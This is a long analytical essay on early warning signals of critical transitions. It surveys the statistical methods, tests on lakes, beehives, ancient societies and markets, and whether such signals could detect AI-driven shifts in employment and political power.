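The analyst then calculates the indicators within a rolling window, a stretch of fixed length that moves along the record. Short windows give noisy estimates. Formulas in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems* (George, Kachhara and Ambika, 2021) imply that a window of 50 observations has a standard error of at least 20 per cent for the variance and about 0.14 for an autocorrelation near 0.37. With yearly data, a fall in the recovery rate from 1 to 0.8 would raise the autocorrelation by only 0.08, which could easily go undetected in such a window. Long windows give steadier estimates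 but blur the late rise in the indicators. Dakos and colleagues used windows half as long as the record, which is common, but a record contains only two windows of that length that don't overlap.

Most researchers use Kendall's tau to measure whether an indicator is rising. Tau is the share of all pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. The sequence 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 has six pairs, of which five rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. In the simulated record, tau for autocorrelation was 0.94.

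A high tau is weaker evidence than it seems, because overlapping windows share most of their data and the indicator drifts smoothly even when nothing is changing. In *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022) simulated 400 records of a grazed stock under constant conditions. One value of tau exceeded 90 per cent of the results when the window covered 5 per cent of the record, but only 60 per cent when it covered half.

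Another test used 400 simulated records in which grazing increased towards the fold. With at least 2,000 observations, tau was usually positive, but with 200 or fewer it was negative about as often as positive. The test was demanding because grazing stopped well short of the fold. Still, 40 years of quarterly economic statistics would provide only 160 observations.

The last step is to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a trend. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series that resembled their detrended record but had constant statistical properties. At most one of these showed as strong a rise in autocorrelation. About 7 per cent showed as strong a rise in standard deviation, the square root of the variance. That misses the usual 5 per cent standard, although this indicator met it under most other settings. They recommend repeating the analysis across many combinations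 of windows and smoothing widths, because a signal that appears only with certain ones deserves little trust.

The choice of artificial series can also change the test's result, because a random process with more persistence produces strong trends more often. Chen and colleagues recommend a quicker test that needs no artificial series. It uses the original record to estimate how much the overlap between windows widens the range of tau values expected by chance.

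Neither test can rule out a real trend caused by something other than an approaching transition. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) simulated a system that had no threshold but whose fluctuations grew. Its average tau for variance was 0.87, higher than the 0.78 for a system approaching a fold.

A change of instruments can mislead in a similar way. If measurement errors vary as much as the system and are independent of one another, they halve the measured autocorrelation, say from 0.37 to about 0.18. Switching to an accurate instrument would double the measured autocorrelation without any change in the system.

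### Other indicators

The most direct indicator is the time a system takes to recover from a known disturbance. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a laboratory experiment in which Veraart and colleagues slightly disturbed an aquatic population and found that it recovered more slowly as it neared its threshold. Stronger background noise is less likely to create a false signal in recovery time than in variance. But in their 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues note that the method requires a distinct disturbance and a clear idea of what state the system should return to. Both are often missing outside a laboratory.

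Skewness measures how lopsided fluctuations are. Near a fold, the slope is gentler on the side facing the hilltop, so the system strays further that way. In the cubic model at h = 0.3, the pull back to the resting state is about three times as strong from 0.2 below it as from 0.2 above it, compared with less than twice as strong at h = 0. Skewness can rise or fall before a shift, depending on whether the other state lies above or below the present one. Skewness is a weak signal, and its trend in the simulated grazing record was well within what chance would produce.

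When noise is strong, a system may flicker, jumping into the other state and back several times before it stays there. In a second simulation with stronger noise, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues found that these jumps became more frequent and raised the variance for most of the record. The variance fell near the end because the system spent nearly all its time in the new state. Flickering is better evidence of a second stable state than slowing is, but it comes late, when the system has already begun to enter that state.

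Spatial indicators compare many places at one moment, so they do not need a long record. As recovery slows, neighbouring patches of vegetation tend to become more alike, while differences across the whole landscape grow. Most of the theory assumes that the places are similar, which is rarely true of towns or firms. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, studies networks whose members differ even when all of them are stable. In these networks, spatial variance combines the lasting differences between members with the random fluctuations that slowing amplifies. As conditions change, the lasting differences may shrink enough to hide the growth in fluctuations. In Masuda's simulations, the same indicator could rise or fall on the same network, depending on what drove the change. Subtracting each member's earlier value improves the variance signal but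 does little for spatial skewness.

### Newer methods

An analyst can test whether a model with an approaching threshold fits the data better than one without, instead of looking for any upward trend. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions (2012)* used this approach to measure the trade-off between missed shifts and false alarms. It found that common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that a model-based indicator could do better.

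Masuda's 2026 method, TIPMOC, applies this idea to the variance alone. Near a fold, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, which is proportional to the square root of the distance to the fold. The variance should therefore rise ever more steeply as the system approaches the fold. TIPMOC fits a steepening curve and a straight line to the variance, and raises an alarm when the curve fits much better at three successive values of the driver. The estimated threshold is the driver value at which the fitted curve becomes infinite.

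In simulations, Masuda detected the approaching threshold in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the system, and had no false alarms in 200 runs without a threshold. But half of those 200 runs were an easy test because their variance rose in a straight line, which is exactly the alternative TIPMOC tests against. Noise that grew at an accelerating rate might well cause false alarms. The estimates of the threshold's position were much less reliable. With a tolerance of 10 per cent of the driver's range, 91 per cent of estimates were correct for one system but only 21 per cent for another. Masuda did not try the method on real data because experimental evidence that variance rises as the method assumes remains limited.

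Other researchers train neural networks on many simulated records, some of which end in a shift. Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) introduced one such network, a classifier called EWSNet, in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*. They also applied it to past climate changes and population collapses. In *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025) trained a network to predict when a shift will happen, even from irregularly spaced observations.

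A neural network can detect patterns that autocorrelation and variance miss, but it may fail on systems unlike those in its training data. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that such classifiers are still prone to false alarms in these cases. Some also assign a probability of 100 per cent to a shift well before it happens, and it is unclear how to interpret that figure when the driver could still reverse.

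*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem with TipPFN, a network that can also take example records from the system being studied. The paper scores each method by the chance that it ranks a record heading for a shift as riskier than one that is not, so guessing would score 0.5.

Across 15 simulated and real systems, TipPFN averaged 0.66 without examples and 0.84 with two examples, while the trend in variance averaged 0.57. With two examples, it scored between 0.67 and 0.91 on four models of rate-induced tipping, which its training data did not include. Some of this advantage came from extra variables that carried information about the driver. On recordings of epileptic seizures and on a noisy laboratory system, TipPFN scored close to 0.5 even with examples. A society facing an unprecedented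 change would have no earlier records of the same shift to supply as examples.

Forecasting the date of a shift requires extrapolation. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls in a nearly straight line as the driver rises, so an analyst can extend the line to zero to estimate the fold. In the cubic model, the square is 4 at h = 0 and about 1.74 at h = 0.2. A line through these two points reaches zero at h = 0.353, reasonably close to the true fold at 0.385. These recovery rates are exact, but estimates from noisy data would scatter widely. To convert the result into a date, the analyst must also know how fast the driver will rise.

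Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast should cover a fixed period, because nobody can test a prediction that a shift will come at some unspecified time. How strong a signal should trigger an alarm depends on the drawbacks of preventive action and of false alarms. If preventive action has no drawbacks, people should take it without waiting for a warning. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence if false alarms are expensive or make people stop listening.

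### What the theory requires

According to Du Plessis and colleagues, the usual methods rest on four conditions that researchers do not always state:

1. The driver moves slowly through a fold or similar threshold, where a stable state loses its stability.
2. The noise is weak and has a simple structure, usually with each shock independent of the last.
3. There are enough accurate observations, taken often enough, to estimate the recovery rate.
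4. The driver changes in a consistent direction, and the system is close enough to the threshold for the standard equations to apply.

The first condition excludes many of the shifts caused by noise, speed or cascades. The second fails if, for example, the weather becomes more persistent. A lake's readings would then resemble each other more from one month to the next, even though the lake recovered as fast as before. The fourth matters most for forecasts, because an extrapolated trend becomes useless if the driver speeds up or reverses, or if the system passes a smaller threshold first. Du Plessis and colleagues add that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets the conditions.

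*Tipping points in complex ecological systems (2026)* explains that autocorrelation can serve as a warning only if the measured quantity strongly reflects the part of the system that is slowing down. For example, a lake's water level might show no warning, however slowly the lake's plants recovered. The same problem arises for a society if the available statistics track something other than the weakening feedback.

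Autocorrelation and variance do not always rise before a critical transition. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models in which the system recovers faster from small disturbances even as the disturbance needed to tip it gets smaller. Autocorrelation and variance therefore fall before the shift, and reading that fall as a sign of stability would be falsely reassuring.

### Slowing before smooth and reversible changes

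Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, showed that the same signals can appear when no sudden shift is coming. One of the models that Masuda used to test TIPMOC makes this easy to see. It describes a population x that grows towards a limit of 10 while harvesting removes a share u of it per unit of time:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − ux

The population settles at 10(1 − u), so it declines linearly as the harvesting rate u increases and reaches zero at u = 1. Its recovery rate is 1 − u. As u rises from 0 to 0.9, recovery becomes ten times slower, but the population declines smoothly from 10 to 1. If harvesting then stops, the population grows back to 10. Someone who saw only the rising autocorrelation and variance might expect a collapse that would be hard to reverse.

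In principle, the pattern of slowing could distinguish the two cases. The recovery rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the threshold in this model, but to the square root of that distance near a fold, so the variance rises differently. In practice, Masuda's estimates varied too much from run to run for TIPMOC to tell which kind of threshold was approaching. EWSNet was trained on both sudden and smooth transitions, but Deb, Mahendru and colleagues (2024) still describe forecasting which type will occur as an open problem in *Optimal sampling of spatial patterns improves deep learning-based early warning signals*.

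Slowing can also occur when a system responds steeply but has no threshold, as in the lake with moderate nutrient recycling. A government that detected clear slowing would therefore need separate evidence about the feedbacks to judge whether it could safely wait and reverse the change later.

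## How well warning signals have performed in nature and society

The most convincing success for warning signals outside a laboratory comes from a small lake in northern Wisconsin. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the lake's food web over three years and watched for the signals that theory predicts. The signals have performed much worse in tests on ordinary monitoring records, and almost all the evidence from human societies comes from events whose outcome was already known.

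### An experiment on a whole lake

In early 2008, small fish that eat water fleas dominated Peter Lake, which covers about six acres. The lake held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009, and the survivors began to eat small fish as they grew. The small fish declined, larger water fleas took over, and the amount of algae swung up and down. By mid-August 2010, the lake resembled neighbouring Paul Lake, where bass had dominated all along.

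Paul Lake was the control. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, both lakes are isolated and undeveloped. They had the same weather, so a signal that appeared only in Peter Lake was probably due to the bass. Every five minutes, floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, which shows how much algae the water contains. The researchers calculated the indicators for each day from the previous 28 days of data.

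In July 2009, the recovery rate in Peter Lake fell almost to zero and the autocorrelation approached one. Variance was high for most of 2009 and the first part of 2010. The food web finished changing in August 2010, about 13 months after recovery had slowed.

But this lead time is measured to the end of the shift, and the food web was already changing when the signals appeared. A manager who saw them would have had a year before the new food web settled, but might already have been too late to save the old one. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have reversed the change. They cite models in which prompt action after a warning reverses some shifts but not others.

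The team also designed the experiment to make the signals as easy as possible to detect. They increased the pressure slowly relative to the lifespan of the algae, took frequent and accurate measurements, and compared the results with a control lake. Few managers have a comparable undisturbed system to use as a control, and no government does. The experiment changed only one lake, and the researchers could not identify the exact mechanism of the shift. It is good evidence that slowing can appear well before a food web has finished changing, but it doesn't show that the lake passed a fold.

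### Nine lakes in ordinary monitoring records

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel. It first checked which lakes had gone through a critical transition. A lake qualified if its plankton changed abruptly, both over time and in relation to temperature and nutrients, and if plankton numbers clustered around two levels with some sign of hysteresis.

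The researchers applied this test separately to the plant plankton and the animal plankton of each lake, which made 18 cases. Only four passed, each in a different lake. In Lake Washington, for example, the plant plankton passed but the animal plankton did not. Someone monitoring only one kind of plankton could therefore miss a transition in the other. Neither kind passed in Lake Mendota, which earlier research had listed as having shifted.

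This left 44 series that were heading for a critical transition and 242 that were not. O'Brien and colleagues cut off each series in the first group before its transition, then measured how often each method classified a series correctly. They removed trends and seasonal patterns in the ways that worked best on the lakes that did shift, which gave the methods some advantage.

Most methods did no better than chance. The best one combined several series from a lake and added new data as they arrived. It was right in about 59 per cent of cases with monthly data and 71 per cent with yearly data, but both figures are so uncertain that they are compatible with chance. The usual method, a rolling window on a single series, was right in only 29 per cent of cases with yearly data.

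The neural network EWSNet was right about 41 per cent of the time. One version detected 92 per cent of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but it also raised a false alarm for 80 per cent of the others. At those rates, it would raise about 234 alarms across the 286 series, of which about 40 would be correct. Another version, which scaled the data differently, raised far fewer false alarms but missed 88 per cent of the transitions.

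These results depend on the classification of the lakes, which O'Brien and colleagues call a best guess. Hysteresis becomes visible only if the pressure on a lake eases, so some lakes in the second group may have had an undetected fold. A few of the false alarms might then have been justified. The methods would probably still be unreliable, because they also did poorly on many of the series that were clearly shifting.

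### Ten beehives

Proverbio and colleagues had a cleaner comparison because they knew which colonies had died. In 2018, researchers in northern Italy placed two groups of five beehives four kilometres apart. They treated one group against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite that is the main cause of colony collapse, and left the other untreated. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep a hive near 35°C in summer, so temperature might show how well a colony is coping. All five treated colonies survived, and four of the five untreated ones collapsed.

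Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the untreated hives, as theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy hives too. Someone who looked only at the untreated hives could therefore have reported a success. The table shows how well each indicator distinguished the two groups, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
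|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A fall in hive temperature was the simplest indicator and the best, performing slightly better than autocorrelation, but it was not much use as an alarm. Proverbio and colleagues worked out which strength of decline best separated the groups and noted when each hive first passed it for at least five days in a row. With the 20-minute readings, all ten hives did so by late October, including the five healthy ones. With daily averages, the alarm missed two of the colonies that collapsed and went off in all five healthy hives. The alarms tended to come earlier in the untreated hives, which could be of some help to a beekeeper, but with only ten colonies, none of these differences is reliable.

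Temperature was a poor guide to the number of bees. In some hives it stayed steady from August to October while the colony shrank. The fluctuations were also unlike the simple, independent shocks that the theory assumes. In simulated colonies, a year of measurements gave no lasting signal, however often the researchers sampled. Getting one took about 1,600 days of data, more than four years, but mites can destroy a colony in one or two years.

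Proverbio and colleagues conclude that there are three separate questions: whether a system slows down, whether people can measure the slowing, and whether the measurement predicts what happens. Most reports of success concern the first two.

### Why looking only at collapses is misleading

Published studies report far more success with warning signals than the lake and hive cases would suggest. Dakos and colleagues searched two decades of research and found 229 papers that had tested warning signals on real data. About 68 per cent reported that the signals had worked and only 3 per cent that they had failed, while the rest had mixed or unclear results. None of the social science papers, which made up 12 per cent of the total, reported an outright failure.

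Dakos and colleagues warn against taking these figures at face value. Many of the successes came from simple laboratory systems, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. Most studies also started from a shift that had already happened and looked for signals before it. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, for example, describe a study of lake sediments that found flickering between clear and murky water years before the lake turned murky for good. The researchers had a reason to examine that lake rather than one that flickered and stayed clear.

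Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that this kind of selection can produce false warning signals. They simulated populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a fold, but 266 populations eventually died out by chance. They cut off each of these records just before the population crossed the threshold, as an analyst would, and applied the usual tests for rising variance and autocorrelation. Both signals were more common in these records than in the simulations as a whole.

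The false signals appear before chance collapses, even though recovery has not slowed. The population is pulled back towards its normal size, so it can reach the threshold only through an unusually long run of losses close together. During such a run, each observation resembles the one before it, which raises the autocorrelation, and the population is further from its average than usual, which raises the variance.

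Boettiger and Hastings do not count these cases as successes, even though the populations did collapse, because a population in the middle of such a run will usually recover. The signal appears in the records of the few populations that happen to collapse, but someone who acted on it when it appeared would be wrong most of the time.

They compare the mistake to a 1968 Californian criminal case. A mathematician told the court that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the defendant was convicted. The state's supreme court overturned the verdict. In a population of many millions, several people may fit a rare description, so a person who matches may have a substantial chance of being innocent, even though any given innocent person is very unlikely to match.

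The same confusion can arise with societies. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 societies will collapse in the next century, and that a signal appears in 16 of those 20 and in a fifth of the other 980. A historian who studies only the collapses will find the signal in 80 per cent of them and may conclude that it predicts collapse well. But the signal will have appeared in 212 societies, and only about one in 13 of those will collapse.

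Analysts cannot solve the problem by cutting the record off earlier, because they don't know where the unlucky run began. If a fold really was approaching, they would also throw away the part of the record where slowing is strongest. Fitting a model of an approaching fold worked better and gave no false signals in the 266 records, though Boettiger and Hastings do not claim that it always would. It is safer to include systems that did not collapse, as Carpenter's, O'Brien's and Proverbio's teams did, but most of the studies of human societies did not include them.

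### Pueblo farmers in the American Southwest

Between about 500 and 1300 CE, Pueblo farmers in what is now the south-western United States went through several long building booms. Each ended in a slump, after which people built in different places and changed their architecture and pottery. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) examines whether these societies had become fragile before each change.

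The data came from the timbers of old buildings. Tree rings show the year each tree was felled, so the number of trees felled per year is a rough measure of building activity. The researchers theorized that people kept to established ways partly because their neighbours did. As shortages, inequality or violence made those ways less attractive, unrest after a bad harvest would take longer to die down, and building would take longer to return to normal. A simple model of this kind of conformity has two stable states and a fold, much like Granovetter's model of riots.

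The researchers removed the long-term trend from each boom and calculated the indicators in a moving window, usually of 60 years. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five changes. By comparing the trends with those in randomised series, they estimated that chance would produce such a set of rises in autocorrelation about 0.4 per cent of the time. Bad weather does not seem to explain the pattern, because conditions for growing maize had been equally poor at other times without any collapse.

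The exception was the last and most dramatic change, when all the remaining farmers left the Four Corners region in the late thirteenth century. The indicators showed no clear trend in the decades before it. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the departure, which coincided with a severe downturn in the climate, to outside pressures. That explanation is reasonable, but anyone relying on slowing would still have missed the biggest event in the record.

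The result for the other four is striking, and the yearly data are unusually good for archaeology, but there are three reasons to be careful. First, the researchers picked the start of each slump by eye. Second, they studied only booms that ended in a slump, and their randomised series do not correct for this because those series did not have to end in one. Third, the number of timbers grew during each boom. Chance affects larger counts proportionally less, which can raise the measured autocorrelation, and larger counts usually have a larger variance as well.

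*Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation* (Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues, 2016) compares two parts of the same region. In the late thirteenth century everyone left Mesa Verde, where perhaps 20,000 people had lived in the core area alone. At Zuni, people moved from scattered houses into large planned towns within about a generation, but they stayed in the region. The researchers measured only variation in the sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings and settlements, because their time steps were too coarse to measure autocorrelation.

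Spielmann and colleagues had expected less variation at Zuni, but settlement sizes became more varied before the change in both places, so this signal could not distinguish a society about to reorganise from one about to leave. A second measure, variation in the size of public buildings, rose only at Mesa Verde. They interpret this as a sign that people there were losing faith in shared institutions, while those at Zuni managed to steer the change. This interpretation is appealing, but it is based on only one society of each kind.

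Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals* (2023) cites this work as evidence that variance in settlement size reliably indicates collapse, but overlooks the result from Zuni. The two Pueblo studies also disagree about the final departure. Spielmann and colleagues found a signal before people left Mesa Verde, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found none in the last decades of building. The studies used different data and periods, so both may be right, but an official at the time would have needed to know which measure to trust.

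### Neolithic Europe and the ageing of states

Farming spread across Europe in the Neolithic, and in many regions the population grew quickly and then crashed. Sean Downey and two colleagues looked for warning signals before these crashes. Their data covered more than 2,000 archaeological sites in nine regions, according to *Societal collapse can be foretold if you see the early warning signs* in Cosmos. They estimated population from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more material to date. In seven of the nine regions, autocorrelation and variance rose before the population collapsed.

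A radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, often spanning a century or more. Adding up many of these ranges produces a smooth curve in which neighbouring decades resemble each other, whatever happened to the population. This smoothing alone would not make autocorrelation rise over time, but a change in the number or precision of the dates could. Downey's team used simulations to test for such effects and concluded that they were unlikely to explain the pattern.

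The selection problem is harder to dismiss. Seven of the nine collapses had a signal, but that share doesn't show how often the signal would appear in a population that kept growing. *Statistical study offers evidence of warning signs before Neolithic community collapse* (2016), a news report, describes the researchers as using the signals to predict with remarkable accuracy which communities would collapse, although the collapses had ended thousands of years earlier.

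Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) asked in *The vulnerability of aging states* whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death, on 324 premodern states over five millennia (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). The risk of ending rose over the first 200 years of a state's life and then levelled off.

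The rise in risk fits the idea that states slowly lose resilience until they collapse under a drought or invasion they would once have survived. It doesn't show that they passed a fold, and the researchers did not examine whether states recovered more slowly from shocks as they aged. The risk may level off because old states stop getting weaker, or because the weaker ones have already disappeared. Either way, the finding is about averages, so the rulers of a 150-year-old state could have learned that its risk was higher than in its youth, but not whether the next decade was especially dangerous.

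### Financial crashes

Financial markets should be a good place to look for warning signals, because prices are recorded accurately every day and crashes are easy to date. Global Tipping Points' *Predicting tipping points* (2023) reports varying success in finding signals before economic shocks.

In 2016 Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues examined American and European share indices before the major crashes of the past century. Variance rose strongly before the crashes, but autocorrelation did not, so they found no evidence of critical slowing down. They suggested instead that the shocks had become stronger until one caused a crash, as in noise-induced tipping. Rising variance might still be a useful sign of danger, but they warned that it could cause false alarms.

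In a 2019 paper, Cees Diks, Cars Hommes and Juanxi Wang studied four crises. They found evidence of slowing before the crash of October 1987, but mixed results for the Asian crisis of 1997, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the global crisis of 2008. The two teams disagree even about 1987, although both had excellent data for it. The result seems to depend on how researchers process the prices, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on poorer data.

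Markets pose a further problem that lakes do not, because the people in them try to predict what will happen and act on their predictions, as Global Tipping Points notes. If traders came to believe that a certain rise in autocorrelation meant a crash in six months, many would sell at once. The crash might then come early, or the selling might lower prices gradually and prevent it. A signal that worked in the past could stop working once people knew about it.

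### Vaccine scares and electric cars

The closest thing to a test on public opinion is a 2017 study of attitudes to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Demetri Pananos and colleagues analyzed Twitter posts about the vaccine and Google searches about measles. They found growing signs of slowing in California and the United States as a whole for several years before a measles outbreak that began at Disneyland in late 2014. In their model, a population with falling vaccination approaches a threshold beyond which many more people refuse the vaccine. The indicators fell after the outbreak, perhaps because it frightened people and so moved the population away from the threshold.

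This case offers some support for the idea that societies can correct their course, but it is weak evidence that the signals were right, because the expected collapse in vaccination never came. The population may have changed course before reaching a threshold, or there may have been no threshold. Social media data can also mislead. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) gives the example of posts that become more alike from day to day only because a holiday or other event is approaching.

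Researchers have also looked for early signs of welcome changes. If most people buy petrol cars because charging points are rare, and charging points are rare because most people buy petrol cars, the market may have two stable states. The petrol-dominated state should then lose resilience before electric cars take over. Global Tipping Points uses this as its case study and proposes measuring the loss by how quickly the market returns to normal after a known event, and by whether autocorrelation rises over a longer period.

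Chris Boulton and colleagues looked for warning signals on a British website for buying and selling cars, using the share of advert views that went to electric cars between 2018 and 2023. This share jumped after events such as a fuel shortage, then fell back. The fall took longer after later events, and the share's autocorrelation and variance also rose. The researchers concluded that the dominance of petrol and diesel cars was weakening.

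The slower return is the strongest part of this evidence, though it comes from only a few events, which differed in kind and size. The rise in variance is less informative because a share close to zero has little room to fluctuate. If chance alone moved the share, its variance would be more than four times as large at 10 per cent as at 2 per cent. Advert views are also a weak proxy for car purchases. Milkoreit's objection applies here too, since electric cars may have been becoming more popular simply because they were getting cheaper and governments favoured them.

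### Hindsight and forecasts

In none of these social cases did anyone make a forecast and later check it. The studies of Pueblo farmers, Neolithic Europe, premodern states, share prices and vaccine scares all examined events whose outcome was already known. The study of electric cars comes closest, because the market was still changing when the researchers examined it. But a claim that the old state is losing resilience is hard to prove wrong unless it includes a date or a probability.

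Knowing the outcome can influence where even a careful researcher ends the record and which window they use. Proverbio and colleagues avoided part of this problem by calculating each day's indicators only from data available up to that day. They still chose the alarm level after they knew which hives had collapsed, but the alarm failed even with that advantage.

No study described here tests whether recovery slows before a democracy breaks down. Dakos and colleagues list politics among the subjects that researchers have covered, and Global Tipping Points mentions opinion polls as a possible source of data. However, a poll of 1,000 people can easily be wrong by two or three percentage points, and switching to larger samples would reduce this error in a way that could look like slowing recovery. Kuran's work on hidden preferences suggests that people may also stop answering honestly as a government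 becomes repressive.

Warnings may work better when the danger involves a physical factor that satellites can measure. Global Tipping Points describes research on food crises that used satellite readings of soil moisture. Readings every three or four days gave the most useful signals, and less frequent readings gave less accurate ones. Measuring soil moisture is closer to monitoring a driver of the crisis than the society itself.

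In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used variance and autocorrelation in sea-surface temperatures to estimate that the Atlantic overturning circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a range from 2025 to 2095. Because this forecast can turn out to be wrong, it is a better test of warning signals than another study of the past. However, nobody can confirm it until it is too late to act.

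Dakos and colleagues suggest a more modest use of warning signals than predicting the date of a transition. If comparable records exist for many places, researchers can rank the places by how quickly they recover from disturbances and give the slowest ones more attention. Researchers already do this for forests. Ranking countries would require long, frequent records of the same variable, measured the same way in each country. The economic and political statistics that come closest, such as monthly unemployment, cover only a small part of what a government would want to know.

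## Whether warnings could be detected in AI-driven economic and political change

Proverbio and colleagues asked three questions about beehives that also apply to AI-driven change: whether a system should be expected to slow down before it shifts, whether people could measure the slowing, and whether the measurement would predict the shift. The answers differ between a single profession, a national economy and a political system.

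### Whether recovery should slow at all

Before looking at any temperature data, Proverbio and colleagues examined a network of the things that affect a single bee's health, with each influence marked as positive or negative. A feedback loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of negative influences and damping if it has an odd number. A system is a strong candidate for alternative stable states if all the loops between different elements are reinforcing, and a weak candidate if only some are. A bee's health was a strong candidate, but nobody can monitor it because every reliable measurement kills the bee.

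In a similar sketch of a profession, using AI reduces skill, and skill reduces the use of AI. These two negative influences form a reinforcing loop, so skill loss is a strong candidate for a critical transition. Workers' share of income is a weaker candidate. Firms can spend their profits from automation on more automation, which is a reinforcing loop. But automation that lowers wages also makes workers cheaper to employ, which weakens the case for replacing them.

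Citizens' influence over the state also involves both reinforcing and balancing feedback loops. People who lose influence are less able to limit the government's use of AI, which can weaken their influence further, but visible harm can provoke protests and new laws. Sketching these loops takes little effort and can rule out some systems, but it doesn't show how strong each loop is.

Models of skill loss predict slower recovery from disturbances near a transition. Krakauer's model has a fold, and so does the simplest version of the model by Frigerio and colleagues. When the benefit of AI in the Frigerio model rises from 0.6 to 0.9, just short of the fold at 0.925, the share of people using AI grows only from about 0.5 to 2.4 per cent, but recovery from a small disturbance becomes six times slower. Measuring recovery would therefore give much clearer warning than counting users.

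That notice may already have passed. In the same model, the state with little AI use disappears once about 5 per cent of people have adopted AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that put adoption among American workers at close to 50 per cent. The comparison is loose, because many of those workers use AI for only some of their tasks, while people in the model do a task either with AI or alone. But in professions that took up AI quickly, any slowing may have ended before anyone thought to measure it.

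Slowing is also less informative if chance events cause the shift. In Park and colleagues' equations, a small rise in delegation dies out at a rate proportional to 1 − K, where K is AI's ability relative to an expert's. This rate falls by 70 per cent as K rises from 0.5 to 0.85, but it reaches zero only when K is 1. In their simulations, random events pushed many people into dependence well before K reached 1. Measuring the slowing would have shown that the risk was growing, but not when the shift would come.

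The theory also assumes that the driver changes slowly, but employers often introduce AI in one step. A hospital that installs new software over a weekend changes its doctors' working conditions at once. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), which looked for slowing in individual students before they dropped out, describes the same limitation. After a sudden event, such as a move to another town, students disengage too quickly for a signal to appear.

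Workers' share of income probably has no fold to approach. It could decline smoothly as AI takes over more tasks. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the American share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. A fall spread over 25 years looks more like drift than a critical transition. AI chatbots cannot have started it, because they appeared two decades after it began, but they could be speeding it up.

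Citizens' leverage is the hardest case, because researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. Models like Kuran's give reasons to expect a fold in political systems, but the variable that would slow down is what people privately think and would dare to do, which is hard to observe. A government could also change the balance of power with a single decision, for example by automating much of its police force. That would be an outside shock, and the theory does not predict slowing before one.

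### The records that exist

Several statistics cover parts of this ground. The table gives figures for the United States, apart from the last two rows.

| Series | How often | Length of record | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs, payroll sample | Monthly | 66 months, or 102 in a longer sample | 19 per cent below the path of less exposed jobs, June 2026 |
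| Labour share of output | Quarterly | Since 1947 | 52.7 per cent, third quarter of 2026 |
| Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income | Quarterly | Yearly figures since 1929 | 49.6 per cent, third quarter of 2026 |
| Use of the AI model Claude, by type of task | Irregular | Four releases, March 2025 to April 2026 | No single figure |
| Democracy indices | Yearly | Decades, and over a century for some countries | Differs by country and index |

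The employment figures come from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow the same group of ADP clients month by month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, this gap was 15 per cent. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

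It is unclear how much of the gap AI has caused. The gap shrinks when researchers control for education, and the two groups of occupations had already diverged around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does.

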